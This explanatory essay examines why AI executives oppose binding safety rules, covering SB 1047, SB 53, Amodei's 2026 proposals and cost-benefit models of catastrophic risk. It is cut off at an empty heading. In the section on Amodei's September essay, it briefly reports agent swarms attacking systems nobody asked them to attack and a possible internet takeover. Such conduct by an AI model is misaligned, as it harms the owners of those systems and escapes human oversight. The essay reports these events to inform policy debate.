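# Why AI executives oppose binding safety rules, and whether their reasons fit a high estimate of catastrophic risk

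## Which binding rules have been proposed, and who has opposed them?

Since 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies that build frontier models (general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time) have argued with legislators, and with each other, over whether the law should require them to make those models safe. Some of the people who run these companies think that AI might cause a disaster on the scale of mass death, permanent loss of human control or extinction. In September 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, put the chance that things go very badly at 25 percent. Even so, most executives with such views did not ask for strict laws for years. Several changed position during 2026. Others still object, and their stated reasons have stayed fairly stable.

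A binding safety rule is a legal duty on AI developers that is meant to prevent severe harm from their models and can be enforced by a penalty or an order. A company's own promises do not count, and neither does an agreement with a government if breaking it carries no penalty.

### Kinds of rule, from weak to strong

The mildest binding rules require disclosure: a developer must publish how it tests for catastrophic risks and what it found. The state can fine a company that publishes nothing or lies, but it cannot restrict the model itself. Incident reporting rules also require developers to tell an authority when something goes wrong, such as a model escaping its developer's control. A law that imposes only these two duties is called a transparency law.

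Under mandatory outside testing, a government agency, or a private body that the government licenses, tests whether a model could, say, help someone build a biological weapon. A test result alone doesn't keep a model off the market, so proposals for testing often come with a fourth kind of rule, a power to block a release. The strongest kind lets the government halt a training run or forbid the developer to use a finished model internally. The restriction on internal use matters because developers use new models in their own research, and a government that could only block releases would have no control over a model that was never released.

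Officials need to know more to enforce rules that give the state more power. Almost anyone can check whether a company has published a safety document, but blocking a model requires someone to decide how much danger is too much and to have a test that can measure that danger.

### SB 1047 and the transparency laws

California's Senate Bill 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, was the first serious American attempt at rules near the strong end. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and exceeded a compute threshold of 10^26 training operations. Before training such a model, a developer had to write a safety protocol, secure the model against theft and build in a way to shut it down completely. The developer could not release a model that carried an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a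 biological weapon or $500 million of damage from an attack on infrastructure. From 2026 an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year, and developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident.

No agency would have licensed models in advance. The state's attorney general would have had to go to court for an order or a penalty. If a violation had caused harm or an imminent threat, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30 percent for a repeat violation.

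OpenAI, Google, Meta, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and several California Democrats in Congress opposed the bill. Elon Musk, who owns a frontier developer, supported it. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but this was much weaker support than campaigning for it. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his veto message, Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he objected to the bill's design. He said that a threshold based on size and cost would miss smaller models that might be just as dangerous, and that the bill did not consider whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

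The laws that followed were milder. Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to publish a safety framework and a report with each new frontier model. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it threatens lives, and a violation can cost up to $1 million. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on terms close to California's, with a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents. Neither law lets the state keep a model off the market. Illinois followed with SB 315 in 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei lists all three as transparency legislation that Anthropic helped pass, and says the company wanted the evidence from such laws to guide stricter ones later.

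By the middle of 2026, even developers wanted to keep these rules, at least in federal form. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a frontier developer's blueprint that would write SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 into federal law and override the states' own laws on the subject. The blueprint would also strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates frontier models.

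### Amodei's three proposals of 2026

In June 2026 Amodei went further than any of these laws. His central demand was that the government should block dangerous AI (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). He argued that transparency had been right for 2023 and 2024, but "now the risks are clearly here". His main evidence was Anthropic's own model Claude Mythos Preview. He thought its ability to find weaknesses in software had shown that frontier models could threaten banks and critical infrastructure.

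The proposal used aviation as its template. Models above a compute threshold would have to be tested by a qualified third party for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a model's deployment only on those four grounds, with safeguards against political favouritism. Developers would also have to protect their models' parameters from theft and report incidents promptly. In the same month, Anthropic (2026) published a framework that combined similar duties for frontier developers with public investment in defences against biological and cyber attack.

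The second proposal, on 12 September, was about speed. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two causes for alarm. Since about the summer AI had been advancing much faster, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The other cause was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, among them those of the AI company Hugging Face. The damage was small. Amodei's worry was that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm, equally badly aligned, could take over much of the internet. The essay proposed a plan in three steps:

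1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this at once and asked governments to require it of the others.
2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

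The essay said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Amodei thought that a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones, but that even an extra year or two would now be useful.

The third proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, turned this into an outline for legislation with five principles. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) gives the fullest press account of them. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and to disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models, and the government could block both commercial releases and internal training or use.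 Embedded evaluators would become compulsory. A "speed limit" would, for a set period, bar a much stronger new model from helping to build its successors. The fifth principle concerns the pace of the whole industry; Parekh (2026), in the commentator's newsletter *AI*, describes it as capability thresholds that block training or deployment when safety and security have not kept up. Parekh adds that Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed.

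The big change from June is the power over internal training, since the earlier proposal applied only to deployment. This puts Amodei at the top of the scale of rules, but he does not support a moratorium. In the November essay, he still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic also does less than the law its chief executive wants would require. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) pointed out that Amodei recommended waiting 60 to 90 days before a new model works on the next one, while the company adopted a 14-day wait. Anthropic did postpone training its next model from November to January at the earliest.

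### How the sides stood in late 2026

The September essay split the industry within days. According to Parekh, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed it within hours. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) listed Amodei, Altman and Musk among the leaders seeking greater government oversight. Their proposals differed. Altman called for American regulation and an agreement between Washington and Beijing, according to Gonzalez's *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown* (2026). Musk proposed that the leading companies test each other's models for faults before release, which could work without any new state power.

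Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed and said no new laws were needed. He was speaking at a software conference on 15 September, where Amodei had spoken earlier on the same stage (Stanciuc, 2026, *"We don't need any new laws," Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*). *AI安全之争愈演愈烈，黄仁勋：无需任何新法律* (2026), from the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, adds that Huang said a company without confidence in the safety of its product should not release it. The day before, President Trump had telephoned Huang in the middle of a speech in Los Angeles and called talk of AI risk a hoax over the loudspeaker, and Huang voiced support. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, held that AI companies should mainly manage safety themselves.

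Mark Zuckerberg of Meta objected to something narrower, a coordinated slowdown across the industry. He wrote that every lab has the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely, and can slow down without waiting for the rest (ABC News, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*, 2026). Meta had held back its Muse agent for several months on its own initiative. Zuckerberg was still making this argument ten days later (The Express Tribune, *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown*, 2026).

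On 29 September Trump and the technology chiefs agreed on an accord at the White House. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists internal controls, independent audits and scrutiny by company boards among the accord's terms. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The terms were all voluntary, although the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

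| Person | New binding rules | Coordinated slowdown | Date of position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Wants them, up to a power to halt training | Wants slower progress, rejects a pause | 30 November 2026 |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Wants federal regulation | Supports it | September 2026 |
| Elon Musk, SpaceX and xAI | Wants more oversight; proposes that rivals test each other's models | Supports it | September 2026 |
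| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Rejects new laws for AI | Rejects it | September 2026 |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Leaves safety to each company | Rejects it | 26 September 2026 |
| Donald Trump | Opposes them; backs a voluntary accord | Opposes it | September 2026 |
| David Sacks | Leaves safety mainly to companies | Opposes it | September 2026 |

Opposition to one bill is weak evidence of opposition to all binding rules. OpenAI fought SB 1047 in 2024, but Altman had asked the Senate in May 2023 for an agency to license the most capable models. In 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous" for the American lead, and by September 2026 he was asking for regulation again. Even Huang has left room for some rules. *Regulate the products* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he said at King Charles's AI meeting, two days after the conference, that lawmakers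 should regulate products instead. That would presumably allow rules for a car or medical device that contains AI, but rule out duties tied to training a model.

A person could oppose a slowdown and still support binding safety rules. Amodei's June proposal, for example, would have required models to be tested but would not have limited how quickly companies developed them. In his September statement, Zuckerberg was objecting to coordination, not to any bill. But his premise, that companies already have an incentive to be careful and face "significant liability" if they are not, is also an argument against new laws.

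The November proposals got a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen of Columbia University, one of the academics Stanton interviewed, expected the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass.

### The reasons opponents give

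Executives and their allies have defended their opposition, to single bills or to binding rules in general, with seven main reasons:

1. The science of AI safety is too young, so a law written now would harden around early guesses and stay in force after the science had moved on.
2. Legislators should wait for evidence of a specific danger before they impose duties to prevent it.
3. Rules that bind American companies would slow them down and hand the lead to China.
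4. Large companies can afford to comply and small ones cannot, so safety rules end in regulatory capture, the shaping of regulation by an industry's biggest firms to serve themselves.
5. Strict duties would damage research and open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, because their developers cannot control what other people do with them.
6. Customers, reputation and the threat of lawsuits already give companies enough reason to be careful.
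7. Only national governments should make such rules, because a different law in every state would burden developers without making anyone safer.

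## How can a reason be tested against a ten percent chance of catastrophe?

An executive who thinks AI has a ten percent chance of causing a catastrophe can still have good grounds to oppose a particular law. The law might not reduce the danger, or it might do more harm than it prevents. A simple cost-benefit analysis, like those agencies use for road safety and air pollution, can show whether a given reason is consistent with the ten percent estimate. The difference is that the catastrophe would be a much larger loss.

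### The inequality

Five quantities matter:

- p, the chance of catastrophe without the rule
- r, the share of that chance that the rule removes
- s, any chance of catastrophe that the rule adds, for instance by driving the work to a less careful developer
- L, the loss if the catastrophe happens
- C, everything else that the rule costs, from compliance staff to medicines that arrive late

The rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by p × r and raises it by s. It is worth having when the expected loss it prevents is greater than its cost:

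(p × r − s) × L > C

L and C have to be in the same unit, either dollars or lives. r is a share of the risk, while s is itself a probability. If p is 10 percent and a rule removes a fifth of the risk, the chance of catastrophe falls by two percentage points, so two points of added risk elsewhere would cancel the benefit.

Suppose a rule costs one percent of the loss and adds no risk. L then drops out, and r, the fraction of the risk the rule removes, has to exceed 0.01 divided by p, the probability of catastrophe. This threshold, the break-even reduction, is a tenth of the risk at p = 10 percent and all of it at p = 1 percent. At p = 0.1 percent it is ten times the existing risk, so no rule with that cost could break even. Two people who agree on what a law would do and what it would cost can therefore have good reason to vote differently if their estimates of p differ.

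One percent of the loss is a very high price, though. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety policies. From this the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, works out that avoiding a one percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of the country's output per head. A rule that cost one percent of the loss would cost every American that much. Cheaper rules need to achieve far less:

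| Cost of the rule as a share of the loss | Cost per American | Break-even reduction at p = 10% | At p = 1% | At p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100,000 | 10% | 100% | Impossible |
| 0.1% | $10,000 | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| 0.001% | $100 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

The bottom row comes to about $34 billion for the whole country, and a transparency law such as SB 53 surely costs less. So even someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand needs another reason to oppose a rule that cheap.

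The same test works in lives. If catastrophe means the death of all eight billion people, a 10 percent chance of it amounts to 800 million expected deaths, and a rule that removes one hundredth of the risk saves eight million lives in expectation. Now suppose the rule delays advanced AI by a year, and AI would have saved 20 million lives in that year through better medicine. The rule saves as many lives as the delay loses if it removes 2.5 percent of the risk, which prevents 20 million of the 800 million expected deaths.

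The 20 million is an assumption, but it can't be higher than the number of people who die each year from all causes. That number is about 62 million, or 170,000 a day, a figure that the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) uses in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* to argue against long delays. Even if AI ended all death on the day it arrived, a one-year delay would, on average, save as many lives as it lost if it removed just under 8 percent of the risk.

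Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) bases a model on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group puts the chance of catastrophe at 75 percent if development runs at full speed, and at about 40 percent if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan treats the second case as a 12-month pause. The same proportional cut in hazard would lower a starting risk of 10 percent to about 3.8 percent. The pause would then remove more than 60 percent of the risk, when it needed to remove only 2.5 percent to be worthwhile. The model's parameters come from forecasters' opinions, and it includes no added risk from rivals during the pause. Still, the forecasters would have to overestimate the reduction in risk by a factor of about 25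 before the delay stopped being worthwhile.

### Three ways to oppose a rule and still believe in the risk

When p and L are both large, the rule can fail the test only if it removes little risk (small r), adds risk elsewhere (large s), or costs more than it saves (large C).

A rule that removes little risk is a waste however likely catastrophe is, even at 50 percent. Governor Newsom made this kind of objection to SB 1047, complaining that a threshold based on size and cost would miss dangerous smaller models. Bostrom worries that badly designed regulation would be "safety theater", in which box-ticking takes time away from real work on safety. Such an objection has to be about the particular rule, so whoever makes it should be able to say what the rule would miss and roughly how much of the danger lies there.

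A rule can also add risk. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Developers might move the work underground or to less scrupulous countries, which is the core of the argument about China. An exemption for national security might shift AI work into the military, where fewer people can see it. Chips and algorithms might keep improving while training is paused, so that progress afterward comes in one dangerous jump. Or governments might pause too early and find that the public won't support a second pause when it would help. Bostrom puts no numbers on these possibilities, but the argument requires at least a rough comparison of the risk a rule adds with the risk it removes. If a rule would remove a fifth of a 10 percent risk, an opponent has to believe that its side effects add more than two percentage points, or that they add somewhat less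 and the rule is also expensive.

The argument that safety rules would sacrifice too many benefits is harder to make at a high chance of catastrophe than people tend to assume, because a ten percent chance of killing everyone means 800 million expected deaths. Bostrom has developed this argument furthest. He estimates that without superintelligence, the average living person has about 40 years left. With it, medicine might hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, raising life expectancy to about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone, launching it at once raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below 97 percent.

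This calculation doesn't justify opposing every safety rule, because it compares launching now with never launching. A law that requires testing, or even one that holds a model back for a year, leaves people with nearly all of the 1,400 years if things go well. In Bostrom's later models, safety improves with time and the developer can choose when to launch, so the best delay depends on the starting risk and on how fast safety improves. When the starting risk is low, it is usually best to launch at once. As the risk rises, the best delay grows, mostly to between a few months and several years. Someone who accepts the whole framework could therefore oppose an indefinite ban at p = 10 percent, and perhaps a long pause too. To oppose a short delay, they would also have to believe that safety research in that time would achieve very little.

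None of the three kinds of objection reduces the risk. Someone who rejects a law because it would remove only one percent of the risk still believes the other 99 percent is real, and should want somebody to do something about it. A further condition, the replacement rule, is therefore that an opponent who accepts the risk should be able to name another measure that would do more, add less risk or cost less. That measure could be a narrower law, a treaty or public money for research. Newsom roughly met the condition by signing SB 53 a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

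Some scholars who find fault with one measure propose another in the same argument. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, find that taxing developers for the harm they may cause falls short, because developers disagree about the risks and a regulator cannot observe what they expect. They propose instead that the regulator decide whether a new algorithm needs a trial in a restricted setting, then use the results to release or withdraw it. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, recommend keeping a government's options open, and argue that the case for this is overwhelming for anyone who thinks transformative AI is possible. Someone who opposes one measure without supporting another would have to hold that no available measure would help at all. That view is coherent, but it covers every measure, including the cheap ones, and a flaw in one bill does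 not establish it.

Other objections only deny the danger. When Trump calls the risk a hoax, or a critic calls it science fiction, they are claiming that the chance of catastrophe is close to zero. That may be a good reason to reject an expensive rule for someone who believes it, but it cannot be a reason for someone who puts the chance at 10 percent, because it includes no separate objection to the rule's effects, side effects or price.

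### What economists' models add

Economists have modeled the same trade-off more formally, which makes it easier to see which assumptions the answer depends on. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) starts with an AI that raises economic growth to 10 percent a year but has a fixed chance each year of killing everyone. If g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, and v is the value of a year of life as a multiple of a year's consumption, society should keep using the AI until v = g/δ.

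In the United States v is about 6, since people value a year of life at roughly $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year. If δ is 1 percent, g/δ is 10, so society should keep running the AI until people are rich enough for v to reach 10. How long that takes depends on how fast extra consumption loses value. Under logarithmic utility, where each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, it takes 40 years, during which consumption rises 55-fold and the total risk of extinction reaches one in three. Extra consumption loses value faster with a risk aversion of 2, a common assumption, and v then reaches 10 in four and a half years, with a total risk of 4 percent. If δ is 2 percent instead, g/δ is only 5, which is below v, so society should never switch the AI on.

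Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble when the AI arrives, and gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting:

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

At a risk aversion of 2 or 3, even infinite wealth alone does not justify a 10 percent chance of extinction, because consumption can add only so much to wellbeing. Longer lives do justify that risk because, as Jones explains, lower mortality and extinction are measured in the same units, so the benefit does not shrink as the benefit of consumption does. Whether a 10 percent risk is justified therefore depends on whether AI would really halve the death rate.

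An executive could cite the last column to support building AI at p = 10 percent, but not to oppose safety rules, because Jones compares a world with AI at a given risk to a world without it. Anyone willing to take a 10 percent risk for a longer life would still prefer a 5 percent risk, if the wait were short. Jones notes that the model leaves out investment in safety, and that delay may be best while the risk can still come down. Houlden (2024) extends *The AI Dilemma* by adding the option of pausing for safety work and by allowing the economy to grow without AI. Growth without AI weakens the case for accepting a high risk, since people no longer depend on AI to become richer.

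Jones's 2025 paper is closer to the question of rules. It takes the arrival of AI as given and calculates how much a society should spend to make it safer. The people in the model are selfish and put no value on future generations. The baseline is a 1 percent chance of extinction after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a whole year's output would remove half of that amount. Even under these assumptions, it is best to spend 15.8 percent of national output every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. For comparison, the United States gave up about 4 percent of its output in the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was around 0.3 percent.

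Jones then runs ten million simulations with different values. When the risk lies anywhere between 0 and 2 percent, the best spending averages 8.1 percent of output. When it can be as high as 10 percent, the average is 20.7 percent. In a third of the first set of runs, the best amount is zero. Spending nothing is best if the baseline risk is 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, or if the spending is a fifth as effective. These conditions closely match a low p and a low r in the inequality, and a person who has said "ten percent" can use only the low r to justify doing nothing in this model. Because the model covers spending and not laws, it supports a large effort but doesn't favour any particular rule.

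*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models how fast an economy should adopt a technology that might be disastrous. Each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that grows faster. If a disaster comes, some industries will be unable to switch back, and the damage will be greater the more powerful the technology is. Gradual adoption is best because society learns as it waits, with each year that passes without a disaster lowering the estimated chance of one.

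In their example, the chance of disaster is 20 percent, half of the industries that have switched to the new technology cannot switch back, and the damage is between one and five times an industry's output. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology adds 0.6 percentage points to growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8. The more powerful technology should spread more slowly because it does more damage when it fails, and because a short delay loses little compared with everything that comes later when growth is fast. The result reverses for industries where the possible damage is small compared with output.

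This result does not support a 40-year timetable for AI, because the model covers the use of a technology across the economy, not the training of frontier models. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society learns at the same rate however widely it uses the technology. They acknowledge that if early use taught people how to use it safely, some experiments would be worthwhile. The model's reasoning about delay still applies to the dispute about safety rules. An executive who expects enormous benefits from AI cannot simply count them as a reason to hurry, because most of them will still be available after a short wait, and a disaster might destroy them all.

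### Objections to the test

Expected-value reasoning works badly with tiny probabilities. If the possible loss is large enough, even a one-in-a-billion chance of it seems to justify almost any sacrifice, which most people take as a sign that the method has failed. Ten percent is too high for that objection to apply, and people insure their houses against fire at far lower odds.

A fairer complaint is that the ten percent is invented. There are no past AI catastrophes to count, and Jones calls his own yearly risks "completely made up". Besides the 75 percent from the AI Futures Project, Gan cites 25 percent from the group Samotsvety Forecasting for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and medians of 5 to 10 percent from surveys of AI researchers. This uncertainty matters less for a test of consistency, which needs only the value of p that the executive has stated, than for a decision about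 a law, where it is sensible to try several values. At p = 1 percent, the one-year delay has to remove 25 percent of the risk, instead of 2.5 percent at p = 10 percent. The estimated losses from delay deserve the same suspicion, since nobody has measured how many lives a year of AI progress would save.

Gan proposes replacing averages with guarantees that hold in every case the regulator cannot rule out. In the scenario drawn from the AI Futures Project's judgments, a regulator wants to cap the monthly risk and delay development by no more than a year. No policy can guarantee both unless safety research is at least 57 percent as productive as those judgments imply. An opponent could fairly use this result against a politician who promises safety with a small, fixed delay, but because the objection concerns r, it is consistent with a high p.

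"Catastrophe" is also a vague term that people use for different outcomes. Jones means that everyone dies. Gan means an irreversible loss of human control, which people might survive. Acemoglu and Lensman count disinformation and mass unemployment as possible disasters. Amodei's 25 percent was for things going very badly. The definition can change whether a rule is worth having. If catastrophe means ten million deaths instead of eight billion, a 10 percent chance of it is one million deaths in expectation, and a rule that forgoes 20 million lives could not be worth having, even if it removed all of the risk. So p and L have to describe the same event. An executive who gave 10 percent for a broad category of disaster, and thinks extinction far less likely, can reasonably object when someone multiplies that 10 percent by eight billion deaths.

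Some people reject expected value on moral grounds. The examples above count only people now alive, so they don't depend on longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate our choices. Many people suspect that such sums do, but Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that standard cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. Other moral views mostly support stricter rules. Many people think it worse to run a 10 percent risk of extinction than to let a tenth of the population die for certain, although each individual's chance of death is the same, and Jones grants that this intuition could lower the acceptable risk. Someone who thinks it wrong to endanger people without their consent will want still more restraint. In Bostrom's analysis, giving priority to the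 worst off supports less restraint, because the old and the sick have the least time to wait. When a critic complained in an online discussion that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* assumed away most moral and practical problems, Bostrom replied that he did not hold its moral stance all things considered.

Nearly all of the executives' seven reasons are predictions about consequences, such as that the rule will age badly, China will pull ahead, or small companies will suffer. The partial exception is the claim that only national governments should legislate, which can also be a view about who has the right to decide. The executives have not argued the strict libertarian position that the state has no right to restrain research, whatever the odds. The inequality cannot test that position, which is consistent at any p.

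Finally, a chief executive might answer that directors owe a duty to their shareholders, and that a rule that is good for the world can still be bad for the company. This is quite consistent as an account of motive. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a firm does the same calculation as society but counts only the damage that falls on itself, so it adopts the dangerous technology too early. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even riskier gambles.

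However, an executive who relies on this duty has conceded that the rule is justified for the public. If a rule fails the inequality only when the losses and costs counted are the company's own, legislators have no reason to reject it. The duty is also a weaker objection to a law than to voluntary restraint, because a company that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals, while a law slows the rivals too. A regulator also doesn't have to know how selfish a company is. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) considers a firm that ignores some of the harm it does, or stands to gain more than its share, and that may know things the regulator doesn't. In that case, the regulator gets the best worst-case result by capping how fast the firm can scale up the technology and revising the cap as evidence comes in. The regulator still needs its own estimate of the danger to set the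 cap.

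## Would rules written now harden around immature science?

The first of the executives' seven reasons is that the science is too young for lasting rules. They argue that a law written now could lock in early guesses, a problem called ossification.

### The argument and its 95 percent

The fullest version of this argument is in Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, though he no longer uses it to oppose strict rules. In the essay, he asks for a power to block dangerous models and explains why he had not wanted one in 2023 and 2024.

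The argument is that regulators know less than the companies they regulate, so their early rules demand the wrong things. Companies then put their effort into meeting those rules, whether or not they make anyone safer, and the mistake persists because statutes are slow to amend. In 2023 Anthropic could see that AI might one day help someone make a biological weapon, but not what form the danger would take or how best to test for it, and a legislature would have known even less. Amodei thinks Congress can take several years to act, long enough for AI to go from "an amusing toy" to something like a country of geniuses.

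Amodei's evidence for the third step came from his own company. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets voluntary rules for which safeguards a model needs as it becomes more capable. Amodei wrote that the company had seen the problem several times in such policies. He said that with a rigid list for future models, requirements that hardly matter would very likely take up 95 percent of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks would be missing from the list. The 95 percent figure is illustrative, but the experience behind it should worry anyone drafting a law, because Anthropic knew the models better than any legislator could.

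Even if the figure is right, waste alone isn't enough reason to reject a rule. If a well-aimed rule would remove a tenth of the risk, and the benefit shrinks in proportion to the useful effort, a rule with 95 percent waste would remove 0.5 percent of the risk. At a catastrophe probability of 10 percent, the inequality from the previous section still puts the benefit at about $5,000 for each American, or $1.7 trillion for the country, and a testing law would cost a tiny fraction of that. The argument against the rule is stronger if the wasted effort comes out of a fixed supply of safety researchers. Taking them away from useful work might raise the chance of catastrophe by more than the 0.05 percentage points the rule would remove. An executive with a high estimate of the risk should worry far more about misdirected researchers than about the cost of compliance.

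Amodei calls the first step a Hayekian point. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner can gather the knowledge of needs and local conditions scattered among millions of people, and that market prices do this better. His argument fits AI safety poorly, because a handful of companies hold much of the relevant knowledge and a law can make them disclose it. Nobody has the rest, and no market price reflects the chance of extinction. The argument still supports a more modest point, that officials will get technical details wrong and a statute should therefore contain few of them.

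### Both halves of the Collingridge dilemma

Amodei also appeals to the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, set out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, society can still change its course fairly easily, but can't foresee the harm well enough to know what to change. By the time the harm is plain, the technology has become part of the economy, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of Collingridge's examples was the car. In the early years of motoring, a British royal commission thought the most serious problem was the dust cars threw up from untarred roads. The larger effects became clear only after people had built their towns and working lives around driving.

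Opponents of early rules tend to rely on the first half of the dilemma. The second half is a reason to regulate soon, and with AI the time to act could be short. Businesses build their products on a model, nobody can recall a model once its parameters are public, and the companies a law would restrain grow richer and better at lobbying. A 2025 analysis by the California State Assembly quotes the International AI Safety Report's warning that waiting for stronger evidence might even "make mitigation impossible" if capabilities leapt suddenly.

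Collingridge himself preferred decisions that people can easily correct once they discover a mistake. That preference counts against rigid rules, but it counts more heavily against failing to restrain a technology that might kill everyone, because a legislature can repeal a bad testing law.

### What Anthropic wanted from SB 1047

In two letters about SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, Anthropic argued at length that rules written now could harden around immature science. In the first, dated 23 July 2024, Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee that it did not support the bill as it stood, but would if the legislature made all the changes Anthropic proposed. That version would have required developers to test enough to give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause a catastrophe, and to consider guidance that state agencies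 had yet to write. It would also have created a new agency, the Frontier Model Division, to help define the standards, and let the state sue for large penalties even if no harm had occurred.

Anthropic objected that best practice in AI safety was still a matter of original research. Its own safety policy was less than a year old, and the company had found many ambiguities when first applying it to a product launch. It argued that overly prescriptive testing rules risked "locking the industry in" to poor practices.

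So Anthropic asked the legislature to drop the new agency. Under its proposal, the state would act before any harm occurred only if a developer failed to publish or follow a safety plan, lied about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. Each developer would decide what its plan contained, but would share liability for a catastrophe if a poor plan had contributed to it. Anthropic also asked for 15 days instead of 72 hours to report incidents, narrower protection for whistleblowers, and no rules on pricing or on checking cloud providers' customers.

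This was a real alternative that meets the replacement rule, but it is weak for someone who takes extinction seriously. Liability deters companies by making them fear having to pay afterwards. A company cannot pay for a disaster that bankrupts it, and after an extinction there would be no court to make it pay. For the worst cases, only the exception for imminent risk would help, and the state would have lost the agency best placed to notice such a risk.

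On 21 August Amodei wrote to Newsom that the legislature had adopted many of Anthropic's amendments but left out many others. It had removed the Frontier Model Division and greatly reduced the state's power to act before harm occurred. But the Government Operations Agency had inherited some of the division's powers and could set binding requirements for auditors, and the attorney general could still seek a court order before any harm. The short reporting deadline, the customer checks and the broad whistleblower protections remained. Anthropic (2024) concluded, though not with certainty, that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" and that the burden was probably manageable.

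In the same letter, Amodei argued that the immaturity of the science counted in the bill's favour. Companies needed a reason to spend money developing best practices that didn't yet exist, he said, and requiring them to have a safety plan would give them one. He favoured "very adaptable regulation", such as outside auditors, or a required safety process whose contents the law wouldn't specify. He thought detailed rules could make sense in perhaps two or three years. He asked for mandatory testing 22 months later, roughly on that schedule.

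In August 2024, Anthropic called the safety plans in SB 1047 flexible policies, with details that were up to each company. It described the bill less generously when it endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, contrasting the new bill's disclosure duties with the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". That criticism fits the July 2024 version of SB 1047 much better than the one Newsom vetoed.

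### A threshold that aged in fourteen months

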